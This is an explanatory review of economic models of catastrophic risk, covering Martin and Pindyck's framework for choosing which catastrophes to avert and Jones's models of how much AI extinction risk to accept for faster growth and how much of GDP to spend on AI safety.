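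If policy makers can choose how far to reduce each risk, the best choice depends on how the cost rises with the size of the reduction. Suppose two successive partial reductions cost the same as one reduction of their combined size. For example, a deadly virus might come from either goats or chimpanzees, and society could fund research on one, the other or both. Under this assumption, barring exact ties, society should partially reduce at most one risk and either remove or ignore each of the others.

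If the first small reductions in each risk cost almost nothing and eliminating it is infinitely expensive, society should reduce every risk to some extent. Each further reduction in one risk still has to clear a higher hurdle when society is also reducing others.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck illustrated the method with seven catastrophes, setting ρ and g both to 2% and using a power-law distribution for the size of the losses.

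| Catastrophe | Strikes per year (λ) | Average loss | Cost (τ) | w at η = 2 | w at η = 4 | Worth averting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | at both |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | only at η = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | at both |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | only at η = 2 |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | at both |
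| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | only at η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | at neither |
| All seven | | | 15.8% | 33.9% | 44.2% | at neither |

People would pay 33.9% of consumption to avert all seven catastrophes at η = 2. The published figure at η = 4 is 44.2%, which seems to be a slip, since the paper's total for B implies 43.1%. At η = 4, the values of w for averting each catastrophe alone add up to 91%, about twice the figure for averting all seven together.

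Every catastrophe in the table has a w above its τ at both values of η, so under the simple rule society would avert them all. At η = 2, however, it should avert only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. Averting the other five lowers w from 4.8% to 3.4% for a climate catastrophe and from 1.1% to 0.8% for earthquakes, in each case below the cost of averting it.

At η = 4, society should avert the mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods. Climate change joins the list because a higher η gives more weight to rare but severe losses. Averting these four reduces w for bioterrorism from 7.9% to 1.9%, below its cost of 3%. For storms, w falls to just under their cost of 2%, so a small change in the inputs would reverse the decision not to avert them.

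If an analyst calculated each w as though no other catastrophe existed and then applied the ordinary test, the result would be exactly the best set at both values of η. This shortcut doesn't always work (all three catastrophes in the earlier example would fail if they were the only ones society faced), but here the mistake comes from including background risks that society is about to remove.

Averting all seven catastrophes instead of the best set is equivalent to losing only about 1% of consumption at η = 2 and 2% at η = 4. Averting none of them is far worse, equivalent to losing 22% and 34%. On these numbers, averting the main catastrophes matters much more than finding the ideal combination.

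### How rough the numbers are

Martin and Pindyck describe the estimates as speculative and largely illustrative. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate of about a 50% chance per decade with others of around 5%. They knew of no estimates of what it would cost to contain a new virus, so they guessed 2% of GDP. For climate change, they doubled the middle estimate of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

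The figures for natural disasters rest on much more data (2,597 events in 196 countries), but they depend on a strong assumption. Martin and Pindyck assume that the average flood permanently reduces consumption by 1%, although the underlying study found a statistically significant effect on GDP after ten years only for the very largest disasters. Because floods are frequent, a 1% loss from each is enough to make averting them worth more than averting a climate catastrophe at η = 2.

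The best set of catastrophes to avert also depends on η and ρ, which Martin and Pindyck regard as choices for policy makers, with no single correct value. When they varied the two together, the mega-virus was in the best set for every combination they plotted that gave finite welfare, but averting all seven catastrophes was best only when both η and ρ were low.

The model also breaks down within the range of η that finance suggests. With the table's other inputs, R reaches zero when η is about 4.3. As η approaches that point, w approaches 100% for every catastrophe, including earthquakes, because removing any one of them would turn an infinite expected loss into a finite one. This effect already inflates the values of w at η = 4, so they are unreliable as estimates of what people would pay.

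AI is not among the seven catastrophes, or among the risks that Martin and Pindyck mention but set aside (nuclear war, gamma-ray bursts, asteroids and the unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology). Omitting a catastrophe also affects the results for the others. If society can't avert the missing catastrophe, it remains a background risk, and the analysis understates w for every catastrophe on the list. If society could avert it cheaply, the analysis might lead it to spend a great deal on averting several others instead. *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, makes a similar point and adds that accounting for every possible disaster may be prohibitively difficult.

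### Independent, repeatable events

The model assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, so it leaves out chains of events such as a war that leads to a pandemic. It can handle a policy that works against two dangers, such as intelligence gathering that prevents both nuclear and biological terrorism, by treating the two dangers as a single catastrophe.

It also assumes that each catastrophe can recur at a constant rate. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that a climate catastrophe would probably happen only once and that its likelihood would rise over time. Extinction, too, could happen only once. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that halves consumption and strikes once a century on average, w is 25% if the catastrophe can recur but about 17% if it can happen only once.

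The policies in the model are also unusually rigid, since society commits to a permanent tax at the start and the risk falls at once. In *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2016) instead let society reduce risks gradually. In their model, the chance of a disaster depends on something that builds up over time, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and society decides each year how much to spend on limiting the buildup. Each year's decision can then be marginal even if the total effort is not.

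For a single threat, Tsur and Zemel find that society should eventually eliminate the risk if the damage is large enough relative to the discount rate, ignore it if the damage is small enough, and otherwise hold it at an intermediate level. A higher discount rate moves the best policy towards doing nothing.

The interdependence also depends on the form assumed for the costs. In a footnote, Martin and Pindyck accept a referee's observation that the ordinary rule applies again if both the benefits and the costs of averting a catastrophe affect the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. This follows from the formula for R, because giving up x percentage points of growth lowers R by (η−1)x and averting catastrophe i raises it by L_i. Society should therefore avert catastrophe i whenever L_i exceeds (η−1)x, whatever it does about the others. With the table's inputs at η = 2, it should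 give up to 0.5 percentage points of growth to avert the mega-virus and up to 0.13 points to avert the climate catastrophe, and these amounts add up.

Martin and Pindyck consider it much less reasonable to model costs as lost growth, and they are surely right about container inspections and vaccine factories. For AI, it depends on the kind of slowdown. If people delay AI by some years and growth then proceeds as it otherwise would have, consumption ends up lower by a constant percentage, much as under a permanent tax. If they accept a permanently lower growth rate, the cost takes the form described in the footnote, and they can weigh it against the risk from AI without first deciding what to do about the other catastrophes.

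## From lost consumption to lost lives: adding AI to the list

The table measures all seven catastrophes as falls in consumption, although a mega-virus would do most of its harm by killing people. In *Death and Destruction*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) identify this as the main problem with their earlier results. They had been working on a solution since an unpublished 2014 paper, and they published the final version in *The Economic Journal* in 2021.

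The 2015 table already uses a shortcut from that work. Assuming a life is worth six times lifetime consumption, Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to everyone's consumption falling by at least five times that share. They expected the next severe pandemic to kill 3.5% of people, so they entered it as a 17.5% fall in consumption. They converted a million American deaths from nuclear terrorism (0.3% of the population) into a 1.5% fall, then added 4% for economic disruption.

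### Converting deaths into consumption

Let s be the value of a statistical life divided by lifetime consumption. Martin and Pindyck use s = 7, about the average estimate. They count a lifetime as 40 years of consumption, so s = v/40. Jones's v of 180 therefore corresponds to an s of 4.5.

With η at 2 and consumption at 1, utility is −1. Losing three quarters of consumption lowers it to −4, a loss of 3. Most people would accept that loss to avoid dying, so death must lower utility by more than 3. We can get the actual figure from the value of a statistical life. If s is 7, death lowers a person's utility by 7, from −1 to −8. Someone with one eighth of normal consumption also has a utility of −8, so a death is equivalent to an 87.5% fall in one person's consumption.

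For other values of η, the equivalent consumption level is [1 + (η−1)s]^(−1/(η−1)). This is Weitzman's formula for the floor on consumption, with s in place of v. At η = 4 it gives 36% of normal consumption. (The paper prints 42%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

If a share d of the population dies, the fall in everyone's consumption that would be equally bad is

1 − [1 + (η−1)sd]^(−1/(η−1))

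| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in consumption, η = 2 | Equivalent fall in consumption, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 80% | 85% | 62% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 64% |

For very small death rates, the equivalent fall in consumption is about seven times the death rate, but the multiple shrinks as more people die. Each extra death adds the same amount to the total loss of utility, while each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, so a smaller cut is enough to match each extra death. The "at least five" shortcut therefore works only for small death rates, up to about 3.3% with s at 6 and η at 2, so it is nearly exact for the mega-virus. At a death rate of 20%, it would imply the loss of all consumption, which is infinitely bad under CRRA utility, whereas the full formula gives a loss of 55%.

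### What people would pay to avoid pandemics

Let m be the average share of the population that pandemics kill each year, which is their frequency times their average death rate. In the notation used so far, willingness to pay to eliminate them is

w = 1 − [(R + m) / (R + m + (η−1)sm)]^(1/(η−1))

Here R includes the effect of other catastrophes but not of the pandemics themselves, and the rate of population growth is subtracted from it.

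In Martin and Pindyck's cautious case, based on the past century, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills 4% of the population, roughly the US death rate in the 1918 influenza, so m is 0.08%. With η at 3 and ρ at 5%, people would pay about 10% of consumption forever to eliminate the risk. If pandemics have become twice as frequent, as some epidemiologists' work suggests, and economic slumps are also more damaging, they would pay about 18%. Roughly a third of each figure is due to the background risk of slumps.

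These results depend heavily on s. Lowering it from 7 to 3 cuts w roughly in half. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that adding up individual values across a population overstates what society would pay. But even with s at 2 or 3, w is between 4% and 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion for the United States in 2018. The whole budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. w is only an upper limit on what to spend, not a recommended amount, but Martin and Pindyck cite studies suggesting that governments could greatly reduce pandemic risk for far less.

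Population growth matters almost as much as s. The model counts as dead everyone who would have been alive without the pandemic, including descendants never born, so faster population growth increases the loss from each death. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, recalculated w for the mega-virus at η = 2, assuming it kills 5% of people and that nuclear terrorism is the only other threat. They got 26.5% with the population growing at 2% a year and 14.8% with a constant population.

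Including deaths also makes it harder to choose which catastrophes to avert. The living and the dead have different levels of consumption, so the rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, and an analyst has to calculate welfare separately for every combination of catastrophes averted. The 2015 table avoids this by converting deaths into lost consumption first. Both versions assume, when calculating the loss from deaths, that survivors' consumption stays the same. That was roughly true in 1918, but Martin and Pindyck noted in July 2020 that a pandemic can also damage the economy, as COVID-19 was doing.

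### Does the conversion hold when everyone dies?

The formula gives a finite answer for a death rate of 100%, but it is hard to believe. At η = 4, it implies that human extinction is as bad as everyone living on 36% of today's consumption. Jones puts US consumption per person at $56,000, so 36% is about $20,000 a year, more than most of the world's population consumes. Even at η = 2, the equivalent is $7,000 a year.

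Martin and Pindyck justify using the value of a statistical life by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same argument applies to extinction if its probability is small, because a person with a 0.1% chance of dying this year faces the same personal risk whether or not everyone else would die too.

For larger probabilities of death, economists disagree about whether the value of a statistical life understates or overstates what people would pay. In 2019, Martin and Pindyck expected people to pay much more than it implies. In their 2020 draft, they wrote only that people might. A person's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid certain death, and the draft cites an estimate by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour that puts this amount at $447,000, compared with $8.4 million for the value of a statistical life.

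The more serious problem is the assumption about what happens after death. Martin and Pindyck include the benefit of leaving wealth to children or others in the utility they assign to the dead, but extinction would leave no one to inherit it. This utility also keeps rising with economic growth and falling in recessions, which makes some sense if it represents bequests but none if nobody is left. In addition, the value of a statistical life measures what people pay to protect themselves, and leaves out what they would pay so that their children, their country or humanity survives. These problems suggest that the formula understates the loss from extinction.

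### AI as an eighth catastrophe

Martin and Pindyck did not include AI. The calculation below adds an AI catastrophe to their 2015 table at η = 2, with ρ and g at 2% as before. Suppose the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of striking each year, or about 10% over a century, and destroys 90% of consumption. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

The consumption loss from an AI catastrophe has to be fixed at 90% instead of following the power-law distribution that Martin and Pindyck used for the other catastrophes. At η = 2, that distribution gives an infinite expected welfare loss for any catastrophe that destroys at least half of consumption on average, however rare it is.

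Without catastrophes, R would be 4%. The original seven catastrophes reduce it to 2.64%. The AI catastrophe has an L of 0.1% × (10 − 1), or 0.9%, which lowers R to 1.74%. Society would therefore pay 1 − 1.74/2.64, or about 34% of consumption, to avert it while the other seven risks remain. If it were the only risk, w would be 0.9/4, or 22.5%.

People would pay more to avert the AI catastrophe than the mega-virus, even though the AI catastrophe destroys only 0.09% of consumption a year on average and the mega-virus destroys about 0.33%. This is because a single loss of 90% is far worse for them than several small losses that add up to the same amount.

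If society averts the AI catastrophe, it faces the original problem with the other seven, and the best choice is still to avert the same five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. If it does not avert the AI catastrophe, perhaps because no policy would work, the extra background risk makes climate change worth averting as well. Averting a climate catastrophe costs 4% of consumption. After averting the original five, people would pay 4.3% to avert it with the AI risk still present, compared with 3.4% if that risk were gone. Averting earthquakes is still not quite worth the cost.

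The 34% is also too high as a limit on what society should spend to avert the AI catastrophe. It assumes that the other seven catastrophes remain, but society would avert most of them anyway. Comparing the best plans with and without averting the AI catastrophe shows that averting it is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 23% of consumption.

### Why the model can't price extinction

People survive a disaster that destroys 90% of consumption. Raising the loss towards 100% is a poor way to represent extinction, because w reaches 100% well before the loss does.

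| Share of consumption lost | w, with the other seven | w, if AI is the only risk | w, with the other seven, if AI can strike only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| 90% | 34% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 95% | 72% | 47.5% | 41% |
| 96% | 91% | 60% | 47% |
| 97% | 100% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the loss is about 96.4%, the AI catastrophe has an L of 2.64% and R falls to zero. Expected utility is then minus infinity, as in Weitzman's theorem, and people would give up almost everything to avert the catastrophe, even though its frequency and size are known exactly. The limit falls as η rises, to about 81% at η = 3 and 60% at η = 4. The example with a 90% loss therefore has no finite answer at either value, and both values are within the range that finance suggests.

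The infinity arises at losses below 100% because the catastrophe can repeat. Two losses of 96% leave people with 0.16% of their consumption, and a third leaves almost nothing. If the catastrophe can strike only once, as extinction would, w stays below 100% as long as some consumption remains. But if extinction means zero consumption, w is 100% at any probability above zero. The model can be used to price extinction only if it includes a separate value for life.

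Two ways of doing this give quite different results. Suppose extinction has a 0.1% chance each year, the other seven catastrophes are in the background, η is 2, s is 7 and the population is constant. Martin and Pindyck's formula for deaths then gives a w of about 20%. This is less than the 25% in the table for a single catastrophe that leaves everyone alive with a tenth of their consumption, because the formula treats death as equivalent to keeping an eighth of one's consumption.

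The alternative is to add a constant b to utility, as Hall and Jones did. If b is 8, a year of life is again worth seven years of consumption today, but w rises to about 32% because the two methods value future deaths differently. In Martin and Pindyck's version, a year of life is always worth the same multiple of annual consumption. Since each unit of consumption adds less utility for richer people, the utility lost in a death shrinks as the economy grows. With the constant b, the loss grows from 7 towards 8. Much of the harm from a small yearly risk of extinction lies decades or centuries ahead, so the assumption about how the value of life changes with income has a large effect on w.

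### When AI is also a bonanza

The worked example counts only the harm AI might do. Martin and Pindyck extend their model to what they call bonanzas, which are projects such as basic research that raise the chance of a jump in consumption. If a jump multiplies consumption by G and happens λ times a year on average, it raises R by

λ × (1 − G^(1−η))

Bonanzas change R in the same way as averting a catastrophe, so the rule for choosing projects stays the same.

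When η is above 1, a bonanza raises welfare much less than a catastrophe of the same proportion lowers it. Even an infinite rise in consumption would add no more than λ to R. At η = 2, a tenfold rise adds 0.9λ, while a tenfold fall subtracts 9λ. The rise would therefore have to be ten times as likely as the fall to offset it. At η = 4 it would have to be a thousand times as likely, and at η = 1 only equally likely.

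If a policy would stop both the catastrophe and the bonanza, society has to judge it as a single project. Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that would prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism this way, adding the two separate effects on R. They don't combine a catastrophe with a bonanza, but the same addition works. The figures below use the AI catastrophe from the worked example and add a yearly chance that AI multiplies consumption by ten.

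| Yearly chance of a tenfold gain | w to stop AI altogether | w to remove only the danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 29% |
| 1% | 0 | 25% |
| 2% | None; people would pay 25% to keep AI | 20% |

In every row, an analyst who looked only at the danger would support a ban on AI that cost 20% of consumption. With a 0.5% chance of a tenfold gain, people would pay only 17% for the ban, and with a 2% chance it would make them worse off even if it were free. Research that made AI safe while keeping its benefits would be worth at least 20% in every row. The ban and the research need separate entries on the list, and society can choose at most one of them.

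An analyst must also count the lost gains exactly once, either by subtracting them from the benefit of stopping AI, as in the table, or by including them in the cost τ. Doing both would make the case for a ban look weaker than it is.

The table treats gains and losses as independent events that can each recur, so an AI catastrophe could destroy 90% of consumption one year and a bonanza could restore it the next, whereas extinction would rule out every later gain.

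## Jones (2024): how much extinction risk faster growth is worth

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the published version of the 2023 working paper, examines how large a chance of extinction society should accept for faster growth. People benefit from that growth only if they survive. In the simpler of the paper's two models, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the other, it either adopts AI permanently or does without it forever.

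### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler model, consumption grows at a rate g of 10% a year while the AI runs, and each year of use carries a probability h of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−hT) and, if it does, consumes e^(gT) times today's level forever.

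Let s be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 for the average American. Running the AI slightly longer brings extra growth of g but puts every life at risk, at a cost of h times s. Society should therefore keep going until

s = g/h

The AI eventually stops being worth the risk because s rises as people get richer. With today's consumption set to 1, s equals 6 + log c at η = 1 and 7c − 1 at η = 2. At a yearly risk of 1%, g/h is 10, so society should stop using the AI when s has risen from today's 6 to 10.

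| Risk aversion (η) | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At η = 1, s rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. By comparison, US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At η = 2, a 57% increase is enough.

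If the yearly risk is 2%, g/h is 5, which is below today's s of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. The highest yearly risk at which it should start is 10%/6, or about 1.7%. This limit is the same for every η because s is 6 today in each case, so in this model η determines only when to stop.

Log utility also has the odd implication that making AI safer can raise the total risk society should accept. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. At η = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

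Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as made up. The second model avoids having to choose one.

### The break-even risk

In the second model, adopting AI carries a one-time extinction probability p, and everyone who survives enjoys faster growth from then on. Society should adopt AI if welfare with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, 1 − p, is greater than welfare without it. The break-even risk, p*, makes the two equal:

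p* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI)

For η above 1, welfare per person alive today is

b/r − 1/[(η−1)(r + (η−1)g)]

Here b is again the constant added to utility, and it is also utility's ceiling. The effective discount rate, r, is time preference minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Births lower it because a growing population has more people to enjoy the future, and deaths raise it. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1% (a life expectancy of 100 years), so r is 2%. Growth is 2% without AI and 10% with it.

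When s is 6, b is 7 at η = 2, as before, and 6.5 at η = 3. The dollar figures used to calculate this s are out of date, but the Department of Health and Human Services' figure of $13.6 million and consumption of $56,000 also give an s of about 6.

The working paper reports the following values of p*. It uses an η of 1.01 to approximate log utility, and "singularity" means an immediate jump to infinite consumption.

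| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

### Why the ceiling on utility matters so much

The formula for welfare has two parts. The first, b/r, is what welfare would be if utility were at its ceiling from today onwards. The second is the shortfall that arises because consumption is finite, and growth can reduce only this second part.

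At η = 2, the first part is 350, measured in years of today's consumption. The shortfall is 25 with ordinary growth and about 8 with 10% growth, so AI raises welfare from 325 to about 342. Society would risk losing all 342 to gain 17, so the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 17/342, or about 4.9%. A singularity would eliminate the whole shortfall, but this raises the acceptable risk only to 25/350, or 7.1%.

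At η = 1, there is no ceiling. Welfare without AI is 350, so about as much is at stake as at η = 2, but 10% growth raises welfare to 550, a gain 12 times as large as at η = 2. As a result, p* is about 36%.

When the death rate stays the same, the break-even risk for a singularity simplifies to

p* = 1/[1 + (η−1)s] × 1/[1 + (η−1)g₀/r]

where g₀ is growth without AI. At η = 2, the first factor is one seventh, because infinite consumption raises yearly utility from 6 to 7. The second factor is one half, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway.

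A singularity is therefore worth little more than 10% growth when η is 2 or more. But if η is 1 or less, it justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature focuses on values of η above 1.

### Longer lives

An AI that greatly speeds up innovation might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones represents this by halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. This raises p* from 4.9% to 29.0% at η = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at η = 3.

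Almost all of this increase comes from the medical gain. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, p* would still be about 26% at η = 2. Doubling consumption adds little to a person's utility, which is already near its upper bound, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before it.

In this model, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are the same loss to an individual. Only the total risk of death matters, so a fall in one risk can offset a rise in the other. Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes this in its summary of Jones's 2023 lecture as a trade of "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

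The result depends on what medicine would achieve without AI. In the no-AI case, the model lets ordinary economic growth continue but keeps the death rate at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would also halve the death rate, but only after fifty years, p* at η = 2 would fall from 29% to about 20%, with the other inputs unchanged. Medical gains from AI that fall far short of a 200-year life expectancy would still raise p*. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, p* would be about 10%, twice its value with no medical gain.

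### Discounting and future generations

Caring more about the future moves p* in opposite directions depending on whether the singularity also lengthens lives. Jones lowers time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, which gives much more weight to later generations. For a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged, p* falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at η = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at η = 3. It falls because extinction would destroy a more valuable future, while even infinite consumption brings only a limited gain. p* approaches zero as r approaches zero.

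If AI also halves the death rate, p* rises to about 91% at both values of η. The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of welfare is worth about 180 times its yearly amount without AI and 2,000 times with it. A 10% chance of the future with AI is therefore slightly better than a guarantee of the future without it.

This result comes mostly from a larger population. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, there would be about 150 times as many people as there would be with the higher death rate.

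Jones also considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the tolerable risk is at most 50%. The 91% figure therefore does depend on endless population growth, but the tolerable risk remains large without it.

Tom Houlden (2024) explains in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* that a revised version of the model gives a lower figure. The figure is lower because the revision separates the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which society discounts the lives of later generations. If people discount their own future at 1% a year and face a 1% yearly risk of death, a lifetime is worth 1/0.02, or 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years. When η is high enough for consumption gains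 to be negligible, p* is 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

The social discount rate cancels out because every generation gains in the same proportion. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), which summarizes these findings, therefore reports a tolerable risk of 25% even if that rate falls to zero. For AI that brings only faster growth, it gives 2% or less at an η of 2 or 3, compared with 4.9% and 1.9%, respectively, in the working paper.

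The 25% figure is the most credible of the three because it doesn't require a population that grows faster forever. But it is still based on the assumption that each year of an extra century of life is as good as a year of the first.

### Two readings of the same table

An optimist can point to the columns with a lower death rate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are far below 25%, so the optimist can argue that even a very risk-averse society should go ahead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a related argument by comparing the decision to risky surgery, which may kill the patient but, if it succeeds, brings many more years in better health. On this view, developing superintelligence fairly soon could raise the life expectancy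 of people alive today.

A cautious reader can use the first column to reach the opposite answer from the same survey. At η = 2, a 5% risk is slightly above the break-even level of 4.9%, and at η = 3 it is more than twice the break-even level. Even a singularity would raise that level to only 7.1% at η = 2 and 2.6% at η = 3.

The two readers disagree mainly about medicine. The optimist's case depends on AI delivering large and lasting reductions in mortality that would otherwise come much later or not at all. If η is 2 or more, GDP forecasts matter little to the decision.

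Those forecasts matter more near η = 1. Jones deliberately chose a generous assumption for AI-driven growth, 10%. If AI raised growth only to 4%, p* would be 12.5% at η = 1 and 2.5% at η = 2.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks AI can't yet perform will delay the large gains, although the dangers may arrive sooner. If society faces the extinction risk now but 10% growth begins only after thirty years, that delay alone lowers p* at η = 2 from 4.9% to 1.5%.

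### What the models leave out

The second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If the risk is below p*, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting for a safer version could be better still. Jones acknowledges that safety research or delay may reduce the risk, but replies that further reductions may eventually become impossible, and that calculations like these would apply at that point. This defence is reasonable, but it means that p* is a test for the final decision about adopting AI and not necessarily for today's.

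The first model also leaves out growth from other sources, so people who turn off the AI have a stagnant economy. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% and lets the risk arrive gradually. With utility close to logarithmic and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At η = 2, society should no longer start the AI at all. The second model already includes ordinary growth, so this objection doesn't apply to its table.

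Both models also use one representative person, although willingness to take the risk varies with income. At η = 2, p* for 10% growth is about 10% for someone with half the average consumption and 2.4% for someone with twice the average. Jones also concludes that poorer people would be more willing to take the risk. But the formula remains unreliable for the very poor.

A single average also doesn't show who receives the gains. If half the population got 10% growth and the other half stayed at 2%, the average p* at η = 2 would be about 2.5%, half the figure in the table. The half who gained nothing would face the same extinction risk but have no reason to accept any of it.

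The people making the decision may not share the average person's preferences either. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research), Jones warned that entrepreneurs designing AI may be unusually tolerant of risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise the same concern about political leaders and the heads of AI companies. They also question whether η, which describes how people spread consumption over time, should determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts.

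Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk of dying is the same. But if 10% of people die, the survivors can have children and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction. Jones accepts that many people regard extinction as worse and that accounting for this could lower the tolerable risk.

The tolerable risk also depends on how the planner values population size. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) makes the planner risk-averse about the number of people as well as their consumption. In the case of a singularity with a lower death rate, this reduces the tolerable risk from 30% to about 8%. The exact figure depends on the utility function chosen for population, but the drop shows that much of the mortality result comes from treating each additional person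 as equally valuable.

Finally, both models assume that the risk is known. In the second model, this assumption is harmless if nobody can learn more before deciding, because only the average value of p matters. The assumption matters much more in the first model. At η = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and never start it if the risk is 2%. If the two rates are equally likely, it should run the AI for about seven and a half years and accept a total risk of about 11%.

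Learning the true risk would therefore be valuable. Extinction is irreversible, and Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its damage is hard to reverse.

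## Jones (2025): how much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2024) models whether society should use a dangerous AI, and for how long. Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build the technology anyway and considers what share of GDP should go to making it safer. Faster growth is no longer a reason to accept the danger, because survivors get it whether or not society spends on safety. The right share depends largely on how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

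### The Covid comparison

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US economy lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activities to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount to give up. A model that Jones built in 2020 with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people. The deaths also occurred despite the precautions, so the death toll doesn't measure how many lives the precautions saved.

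In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home during Covid mainly protected themselves, and that a government can give a new vaccine to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent extinction also protects everyone else, so it may be less willing to pay. When the paper was presented, the economist Danial Lashkari raised a more practical problem in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*: the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

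### The spending rule

Suppose society spends a share x of GDP on safety and consumes the rest. Spending slightly more costs people some consumption, but it also lowers the extinction probability, p. At the best level of spending, the utility they lose equals the value of the extra safety. Rearranging this condition gives

x/(1−x) = ε × p × v

As before, v is the value of life in years of consumption. The new term, ε, is the percentage by which the risk p falls when spending rises by 1%.

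Jones suggests that ε is at least 0.01, p about 1% and v at least 180. Their product is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety. The value of ε looks modest, since it means that raising the safety budget by 1% would lower the extinction probability only from 1% to 0.9999%. But ε changes with the amount society already spends, so the full model replaces it with a function that links spending to risk:

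p(x) = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1−ξ)^(Tx)]

The risk without any spending is p₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. Spending a share x of GDP each year for the T years until the danger arrives adds up to Tx years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending 10% of GDP a year for the ten years, one year's GDP in total, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5%. Jones sets η at 2 and reduces v from 180 to about 120, because of discounting and because a 40-year-old will have only thirty years left when the danger arrives.

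### What the model recommends

| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
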